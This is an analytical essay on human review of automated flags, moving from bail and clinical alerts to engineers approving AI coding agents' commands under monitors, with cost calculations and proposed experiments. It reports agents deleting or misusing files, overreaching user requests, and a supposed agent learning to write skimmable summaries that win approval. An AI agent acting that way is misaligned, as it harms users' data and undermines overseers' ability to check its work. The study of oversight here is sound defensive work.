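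Greater scrutiny didn't noticeably improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal afterwards. Although the judges overrode fewer serious flags before the vote, misconduct by defendants barely changed. That fits the idea that people under scrutiny follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

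### A tool that did worse than the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a case where the human did better. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose which of 1,891 cases came with a risk tool's recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge rejected 48% of the cash bail recommendations they saw and 11% of the release recommendations, close to the pattern in the mid-Atlantic city.

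Seeing the automated recommendation didn't significantly change how many mistakes the judge made. But always following it would have produced more mistakes than the judge made when the outcome was missed court dates or new violent crime. Most of the extra mistakes would have been false alarms, meaning cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 35% of cases, while the judge, after seeing the recommendations, required it in 26%. Only 5% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. A tool that flags a third of people for something so rare will raise many false alarms, even if it ranks them well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the threshold set by the tool's designers. If a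 tool flags too many cases, people can therefore prevent errors by dismissing flags, even if they are worse than the tool at ranking cases.

The result also depends on how much weight each mistake gets. The Dane County comparison treats a needless demand for bail and a missed violent crime as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to repeat it with other weights, and note that changing the weights can change the preferred decision-maker. A county that considered one violent crime as bad as twenty needless demands for bail might prefer the tool. The data are also interim results from one judge, who may be better than average.

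### Who knows more

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI each performed alone and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
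|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it. But when the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, letting people make the final decision usually gave worse results than using the AI alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

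These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so there are probably many more tasks now where the AI does better without human overrides. The results also varied widely around the average, and the researchers didn't compare high stakes with low ones. But even a stronger model can't use a fact it hasn't been given, so a person who knows that fact may still judge the case better.

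Field studies of other tools suggest the same. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an algorithm helped advisers decide which students to contact. Roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. The article also cites a more worrying experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

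In a field study in Nairobi, clinicians benefited from serious flags that they were free to reject. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool that checked their notes as they worked. A red flag marked a safety-critical problem, and the clinician had to read it before continuing but could then ignore it. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report afterwards that they weren't feeling better.

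No clinician in the study had to follow the red flags, so the study can't show whether the freedom to reject them helped or limited the improvement. An audit of the tool's first version gives some reason to suspect that it limited the improvement. The clinics' quality team rated 85 of 100 responses as good or outstanding and found none harmful, but in many cases clinicians hadn't acted on correct and useful advice.

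Overrides are therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has a specific fact that the monitor lacked or got wrong, and that fact changes the chance of harm. Examples include a caller's description of a child's injuries and a hospital guideline that permits the dose. A general feeling that the flag is exaggerated doesn't count, nor does an alarming case from the day before.

### Finding out what would have happened

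Organisations that run AI agents could answer this question more directly than courts or hospitals can. A judge can't both release and detain a defendant to compare the outcomes, but a company can often run a stopped command on an isolated copy of its systems and ask the user whether they wanted the result.

To test whether overrides help, a company would randomly assign serious flags to reviewers, and do the same with a random sample of the commands that reviewers stopped. Before deciding, each reviewer would write down any relevant fact that the monitor hadn't seen. The company would then compare the total harm from the reviewers' mistakes with the harm from stopping everything and from dismissing everything. It would also compare the reviewers with the monitor's ranking of the cases at the same rate of stopping, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. If discretion helps because reviewers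 know more, they should do better than the monitor's ranking only when they can name a new fact.

The company would need many more cases than it might expect to estimate the share of wrong dismissals precisely. If 3 of 153 dismissals were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.4% to 5.6%, so the break-even point for H could be anywhere from about 17 to 250 times S. Measuring a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 dismissals, and most organisations will take a long time to receive that many serious flags.

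## Do findings from hospitals and audits apply to reviewers of AI agents?

Almost all the evidence on how stakes and accountability affect reviewers comes from doctors answering drug alerts, auditors weighing evidence against a client's figures, and judges setting bail, rather than from people reviewing AI agents. If approving an agent's commands is the same kind of work, AI companies can use what hospitals have learned, beginning with the lesson that people ignore poor flags. Otherwise, a remedy that works in a hospital may not help an engineer. For example, asking for a written reason helps only if the reviewer could understand the case.

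### Similar odds, a different job

Few of the actions that agents propose are harmful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent may work freely. The other 720 needed approval. A second AI agent reviewed them, approved 713 and refused 7. If it judged them all correctly, a person reviewing the same 720 actions would have found about 1% of them harmful. The share was somewhat higher in Leuven, where pharmacists reviewed alerts that doctors had overridden and thought 3.2% needed action.

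Developers also face alerts at a pace similar to doctors. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, often in the middle of a project. Under those conditions, alert fatigue is as plausible among developers as among doctors.

The person reviewing an agent's action is often the one who wants the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that someone who benefits from an action has a reason not to stop it. Auditors, by contrast, work for a different firm from the client. Prescribing doctors are a closer match, because they too want their order to go through. Still, the doctor chose the drug and knows what the order says, and a pharmacist or nurse may catch a mistake later. An engineer usually approves a command that the agent wrote, and it runs at once.

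Commands can also be hard to read. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one example they give, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of script that checked for the file, printed an error if it was missing, made the edit and searched the result. A short command can reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

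Reviewers can't see what a refused command would have done, and they may also miss the damage from an approved one. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

Few engineers risk a malpractice suit or a lost licence by approving a bad command, so what they answer for depends mostly on their employer. It may also be unfair to blame them. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight in safety-critical work, cites an argument that people who supervise drones are morally responsible for a crash only if they contributed to it and understood why it happened and how to prevent it. An engineer who approved an unreadable command may lack that understanding.

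### What a 93% approval rate can hide

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a monitor reviews commands instead of the user, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It later gave a figure of 97% and suggested that many people click through reflexively. That may be true, but an approval rate alone can't show it, just as an override rate alone can't show alert fatigue.

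Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts concern harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. A reviewer who refuses 9 of the harmful actions and 61 harmless ones approves 93%. Someone who refuses 70 prompts at random also approves 93%, but catches fewer than one harmful action on average. Users may also refuse commands because they are pointless or badly written rather than unsafe. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people became less careful, because users should approve more often when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

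A permission prompt is also a weaker signal than a monitor's flag. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user because of the type of action, whether or not anything about it looks wrong, so a user who approves the action isn't dismissing a warning.

Planted commands provide better evidence because the experimenter knows which ones are dangerous. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the monitor caught 937 of the planted commands and missed 116. The testers refused 137 of those it caught (15%) but only 6 of those it missed (5%). They therefore added little protection where the monitor failed, perhaps because the commands it missed looked less alarming to everyone. But the testers worked in a test environment and had no project to lose. An engineer with a production database at risk might check commands more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry to finish.

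Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to read and disagree with than a command. A rejection may also just mean that the user prefers a different approach.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work from people who use auto mode, so the monitor may not account for the whole gap.

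### Users who switch the prompts off

Hospital doctors can dismiss an alert but usually can't turn off the software, whereas users of AI agents often can. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands. Poor flags may therefore hurt an AI company more than a hospital, because annoyed users can turn off the good flags along with the bad.

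Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

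That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start.

These data provide little evidence about stakes. Among agents that Anthropic's customers built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, but complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic also had Claude rate actions for risk and for how independently the agent was working. Few types of action scored high on both, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. People may be keeping closer control of risky work, or they may not have given agents much of it yet.

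Monitors now handle many of the prompts that users once had to answer. After the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so a person would have made 3 decisions instead of 720. Users can also overrule the monitor with a command that, according to OpenAI's documentation, lists recent refusals and lets them select one to override. Trębacz and colleagues say they track these overrides, but they don't report how common they are.

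Research on frequent but weak drug alerts applies better to the old permission prompts than to these few, pre-screened cases. A reviewer who sees three cases in 10,000 actions has less reason to tire of them, but also gets very little practice.

### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports dated February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether users recovered their files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

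Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. Actions had run on automatic approval in 80, the prompt was uninformative in 31, and both were true in six. Many reports had several causes. The agent's built-in safeguards failed or fell short in 218 reports, and the AI model made a mistake in 168.

None of these figures is a rate, because nobody files a report about a session in which nothing went wrong. Automatic approval figured in 28% of the reports, but this doesn't show that it is dangerous, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. If a quarter of all agent sessions ran that way, we would expect about a quarter of the reports to involve automatic approval even if it made no difference to safety. The two figures cover different products and periods, so they don't show that automatic approval is harmless either.

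Accountability alone would have done little for the users who saw the 31 uninformative prompts, because they couldn't tell what they were approving.

### Clearer displays and fewer prompts

Giving reviewers more information seems to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse it.

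The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
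| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

From the first display to the last, reviewers became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77) and leaned less towards approval (c fell from 0.75 to 0.19). Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising the same facts may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that step runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

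The volunteers saw far more harmful requests than a working engineer would, which probably made them more willing to refuse. With the last display, they refused 14% of harmless requests. An engineer who refused at that rate would have stopped about 100 of the 713 actions that OpenAI's monitor approved.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The agent had often guessed a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six people affected noticed.

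The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. Judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

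The third study compared the ordinary record with a display that linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's actions.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

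The gain in accuracy was from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. The study is too small to rule out either a useful improvement or a decline. The size of the increase in misplaced confidence is also uncertain. Several participants said they wouldn't check as thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

Reviewers who see fewer prompts don't necessarily pay more attention to each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another first wrote rules that allowed four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things, forbade them, or required the agent to ask.

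The people who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had mostly chosen "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their group. Similarly, when the Bayview hospital switched off many of its drug alerts, prescribers paid little more attention to the rest. Yan's groups differed in more than the number of prompts, though, and people who had just written their own rules may have felt already protected by them.

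### What developers say they inspect

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) contains the most direct testimony about stakes, from interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. One developer read and approved "every single line" of code for serious systems, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

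The checking view predicts this, but the developers were describing their own habits, and the clicks recorded in *Check the box!* didn't match such self-reports. Serious code raises both stakes and accountability, so the interviews can't separate their effects. The developers were also mostly discussing finished code, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company.

Few of these reviewers watched agents at work. They relied on shortcuts when reviewing the results, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know well. One reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided the code "looked legit", and released it. Accountability could make such a reviewer read all the code again,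 but it wouldn't teach them to recognise a mistake in it.

### Whether reviewing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more steps than a person can follow, so approving them becomes routine. People who leave the work to automation also practise it less, so they are least prepared when they need their skill to handle a rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. If developers then train the agent on people's approvals, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries because they win more approvals.

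If the argument is right, accountability may help less over time, because reviewers must answer for decisions they are becoming less able to make.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan an agent is already carrying out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some support to their point about explanations.

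The wider argument draws much of its evidence from aviation, medicine and other uses of automation, so it partly assumes that those findings apply to AI agents. The direct evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones. Neither result shows whether people's ability to review agents declines over months of use.

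### Testing the differences directly

No published experiment appears to vary stakes or accountability for people reviewing an agent's flagged actions. Hossain and colleagues varied the display, Yan varied the permission rules, and Anthropic's experiment varied neither stakes nor accountability. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes closest on stakes. It studied how 20 students new to delegating work to agents adjusted their trust across tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. Because the tasks differed in all three ways, it's hard to attribute any change in trust to stakes alone.

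A software company could run the missing experiment during its engineers' normal work, after they had agreed to occasional hidden tests. Each engineer would meet one planted dangerous command and one harmless command that looked similar. Both would carry a monitor's flag, and approving the dangerous one would run nothing. The company would randomly vary four things:

- whether the engineer owns the task or reviews it for a colleague
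- whether the prompt shows only the command or also the files and jobs it would change
- whether the engineer knows beforehand that they must explain the decision to a senior colleague
- whether the command affects a test system or a production system.

The company would record which commands engineers stopped and whether they opened the log first. If findings about accountability in other professions apply here, having to explain a decision should affect owners and outside reviewers in much the same way, whether or not the prompt is easy to read. If having to explain improves decisions only among outsiders who can see what the command would do, findings from audits are a reasonable guide to independent review but a poor guide to how users approve their own agents' work. If accountable engineers stop more of both kinds of command without opening more logs, they are probably protecting themselves.

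The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 14% of engineers without accountability stop the dangerous command, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw no flags. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24% with accountability would require about 240 engineers in each group. Testing whether accountability raises the rate by ten percentage points more for outside reviewers than for owners would require nearly 2,000 engineers in total, a little under twice as many people as Anthropic recruited for its own test.

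## What should happen when a reviewer wants to dismiss a serious flag?

When an engineer has read a serious flag but thinks the monitor is wrong and wants the command to run, the company can let the engineer dismiss the flag, ask for a written reason, require a second person to agree, or forbid dismissal.

Each of these makes dismissal harder than the one before, which prevents some wrong dismissals and some right ones. Under the break-even rule for dismissals, with S = 10 and H = 500, allowing dismissals is better than forbidding them and stopping everything only if fewer than 2.0% of dismissals are wrong. If reviewers' error rate is far above that, the company has to improve their decisions or take the decision away from them. The disagreement is largely about whether asking for a reason or a second opinion makes reviewers more accurate or only makes dismissal more tedious.

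### Leaving the reviewer free

People who think reviewers override flags mostly because the flags are poor will want to improve the monitor rather than make overriding harder. In Leuven, pharmacists saw no need to act on 96.8% of the overrides they reviewed, so an extra obstacle to overriding would almost always have hindered a doctor who was right. In Nairobi, clinicians could ignore any red flag after reading it, and they still made fewer errors than clinicians without the tool.

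Letting reviewers dismiss alerts freely works badly for alerts like the kidney warnings in Boston, where nearly all the dismissals were wrong. A hospital that records only that an alert was dismissed can't easily tell wrong dismissals from justified ones, which is one reason to ask reviewers why they are overriding an alert.

### Asking for a reason

A required reason might make the reviewer think again, as the checking view predicts. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) compared 162 randomised trials of software that advises clinicians. The software improved care or patients' health in 58% of them. Systems that required a reason for overriding their advice had about 11 times the odds of success of those that didn't. At that ratio, a system with a 50% chance of success without the requirement would have a 92% chance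 with it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval equivalent to a chance of between 66% and 98%.

The trials randomised clinicians or patients to have the software or not, but nobody randomised which systems required reasons for overriding advice. Hospitals may require reasons mainly for the advice they trust most, and that advice would succeed more often anyway. Roshanov and colleagues also warn that the requirement becomes dangerous if people accept bad advice to avoid explaining themselves.

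Research on antibiotics gives a more direct test. Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic saw the prescribing guidelines and a prompt to justify the order. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (2020), a systematic review, reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more than in a comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A smaller pilot had found no significant effect, but its confidence interval included both a large benefit and a large harm. Seven points is a good result for this field, given that decision support of all kinds raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8% across 122 studies, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025).

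The improvement faded when the prompts stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had needed to justify their orders, while it fell from 14% to 12% in the control clinics. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 8 points to about 2. The prompts apparently didn't create a lasting habit.

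The prompt combined a guideline with a demand for a justification, so either could have produced the effect. These figures also count only inappropriate prescriptions, not cases where clinicians withheld antibiotics that patients needed. This omission matters more for a monitor whose flags are right 8.3% of the time, because a reviewer who accepts a flag to avoid writing a justification will usually be stopping something harmless.

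### What people write when they have to write something

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians had to pick a reason from a list to override a serious drug interaction alert. Researchers then searched the patients' records to compare the reasons given with what happened afterwards, but only for overrides they had judged appropriate.

| Reason the clinician picked | Overrides checked | Records supported it |
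|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 35.5% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60.0% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 80.8% |
| "Other", with nothing typed | 80 | 87.5% |

The least informative answer had the most support in the notes, but for those 80 overrides the researchers accepted any plausible reason they found there, which is an easier standard than checking a specific promise. The sample also came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may follow up less than their colleagues. Still, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gives a company good grounds for treating promises differently from statements of fact. A clinician who promises to monitor a patient may mean it and forget, or the patient may not come back for the test.

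Software can enforce some of the promises reviewers make when they dismiss a flag. If an engineer dismisses a flag on a deletion because they plan to make a backup first, the system can block the deletion until the backup exists.

Reasons lose most of their value when people have to give them all day. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh, where the software produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, but for 37.7% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected". For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which means only that a physician had overridden the alert. Doctors typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and Alsaidan and colleagues classed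 68% of those entries as nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A reason can also help whoever maintains the monitor, even if it does nothing for the decision at hand. For the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, collected reasons from 30 articles and six organisations. ("PC CDS" stands for patient-centred clinical decision support.) They sorted them into six groups:

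- the advice doesn't apply to this patient
- it arrived at the wrong time or went to the wrong person
- the recipient disputes the evidence behind it
- the recipient worries about what following it would do to the patient's health
- it conflicts with what the patient wants
- it isn't practical.

The right fix depends on why reviewers dismiss a flag. If doctors keep rejecting a recommended colonoscopy because the patient has already had one elsewhere, the software needs better records. If they reject an alert because it appears before they have seen the patient, it should appear later in the visit. Anthropic's monitor often misjudges what the user has agreed to, so a menu of reasons for engineers could usefully include "the user asked for exactly this". "Approved by user" would be much less useful because it doesn't specify what the user approved.

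Boxwala and colleagues built the list because hospitals each used their own wording, which made it hard to apply one hospital's lessons at another. They tested it mainly through interviews, and its reasons came from a sample that may not be representative. A reason records only what the reviewer thought was wrong, so somebody still has to find the fault.

### A near-total block that worked, and why an ethics board ended it

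If serious cases make people distrust machines, as the first view holds, companies should trust reviewers' dismissals least when the flag is most serious. That is an argument for a hard stop, an alert that blocks the action unless the person takes a special step.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of an alert at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Hospital pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept ordering them together.

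The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either this usual practice or the new alert. The new alert labeled the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, a clinician could phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

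Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered one. The researchers counted an order as given up if the clinician didn't place it again within ten minutes. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, since some clinicians in the control group could have cancelled later, after the pharmacist called. The alert was most effective in the first three months and became steadily less so, though the groups still differed at the end.

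The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received a preventive dose. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board, which had first asked whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early.

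At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111, so the alert prevented about 85 orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients. By this rough count, the alert was worth having unless a delay was more than 21 times as bad as a dangerous order. But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the alert protected far fewer than 85 people. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

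Blocking a command can do similar damage if the command was meant to fix something. An engineer repairing a failed payment service may need to delete a corrupted table immediately. If the monitor blocks the deletion and the only person who can release it is asleep, each hour of the outage adds to S.

A complete ban makes most sense where there is no good reason to proceed. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of blocking a prescription for isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, when the patient is pregnant. The Boston clinics made doctors give up one of two drugs in fewer than one alert in 200. People may also accept blocks more readily when they are rare. TechTarget reports that a review of research on hard stops found one study that attributed clinicians' acceptance to how seldom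 the alerts appeared.

For AI agents, publishing a company's private encryption keys might belong on such a list, but deleting a production database probably doesn't, because companies sometimes retire databases. A ban is also less disruptive when the agent can reach the same goal in a safer way, as Claude Code usually tries to do after a block.

### Asking a second person

The Pennsylvania alert partly tested this option, since most clinicians who wanted to proceed had to talk to a pharmacist. Pharmacists were involved in both groups, but the alert blocked the order until the clinician made the call. Some clinicians may have given up because they reconsidered, and others because phoning was a nuisance. The trial doesn't separate these reasons, though the four delays suggest that the nuisance mattered.

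Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss "mandatory" reports but still dismissed about a third of them, so the rule left some room for judgment. No workers could dismiss such reports alone, so we don't know what difference the supervisors made.

A second person can catch mistakes, as pharmacists and nurses may have done with many of the inappropriate dose orders in the Boston intensive care units. But two people looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake. In simulated flights, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

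On the defensibility view, a second signature also spreads the blame, and the second reviewer may sign just because a colleague has already reviewed the flag. One remedy is to give the second reviewer the log and any facts the first reviewer found, but hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has made their own.

### The same hours, spent differently

A second reviewer needn't cost much more time if the company saves time elsewhere. At five minutes each, the 218 flags in the running example take 1,090 minutes. Suppose the company instead spends two minutes on each of 180 routine flags and has two people spend ten minutes each on the 38 serious ones. That takes

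180 × 2 + 38 × 10 × 2 = 1,120 minutes,

which is only half an hour more.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses one harmful action in six, and a serious flag can be dismissed only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about a harmful action is 1/6 × 1/6, or 2.8%. If they always make the same errors, it is still one in six. In general, with an individual error rate of p and a correlation of r between the two reviewers' errors, the chance is

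p² + r × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation between errors | Harmful actions that both reviewers dismiss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 16.7% |

The rule also increases needless stops, because either reviewer can prevent a dismissal. If each reviewer alone would stop 20% of harmless actions, two independent reviewers would stop 36%.

If 12 of the 38 serious flags are right, a single reviewer would let about 2 harmful actions through and stop about 5 harmless ones. Two independent reviewers would let through a third of a harmful action on average and stop about 9 harmless ones. With S = 10 and H = 500, adding the second reviewer cuts the expected loss from about 1,050 to about 260. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the second opinion is worth having unless a needless stop does more than about 40% as much damage as a missed harm. The second opinion makes no difference if the two reviewers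 always agree.

The plan also depends on sorting the flags well. Six of the correct flags are now in the routine pile, where each gets two minutes instead of five. If the hurry doubles the miss rate there from one in six to one in three, one more harmful action will get through. At H = 50, that is a small loss. But if that action is a serious one that the monitor put in the wrong pile, the loss is 500, which cancels most of the gain. The company should therefore check a random sample of routine flags carefully.

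Calling the second reviewer only when the first wants to dismiss a flag would save more time. In this example, that would happen for about 23 of the 38 serious flags, reducing the total to about 970 minutes. But the second reviewer would then know what the first had decided, and their errors would probably become more alike. Also sending the second reviewer a few cases that the first wanted to stop would hide the decision again, though each would add ten minutes.

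### If nobody answers

Reviewers sleep, go to meetings and fall behind. A company that requires a human decision also has to decide what happens when none arrives.

The threshold for stopping gives a starting point. In the example, 32% of the serious flags are correct. With S = 10 and H = 500, anything above 2.0% justifies a stop, so a serious action should stay blocked. Only 3.3% of the routine flags are correct, and the threshold at S = 10 and H = 50 is 16.7%, so a routine action could go ahead after a set time. The calculation changes during the wait, because blocking a repair can do more harm with every minute. For serious flags, the system should therefore alert a second named person well before the delay becomes dangerous. A rule that somebody recheck every blocked order the same day might have helped the Pennsylvania patients who went three days without treatment.

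The default for unanswered flags also affects what reviewers find easiest to defend. If flagged actions go ahead when nobody responds, a reviewer can let one through without recording a dismissal under their name, and if they stay blocked, a cautious reviewer can stop any of them by ignoring the flag. Recording an unanswered flag as a decision by the person on duty would reduce the temptation to ignore it, but would be unfair if that person had more flags than anyone could review.

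A shortage of reviewer time quickly creates a backlog. If the agent proposes its 10,000 actions every day, the plan above needs 1,120 minutes of review a day, but two people working eight hours each can supply only 960. The backlog grows by 160 minutes a day and passes 13 hours by the end of a five-day week. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of AI agents. Most decisions then follow the default, regardless of the policy on human approval.

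### Test cases with known answers

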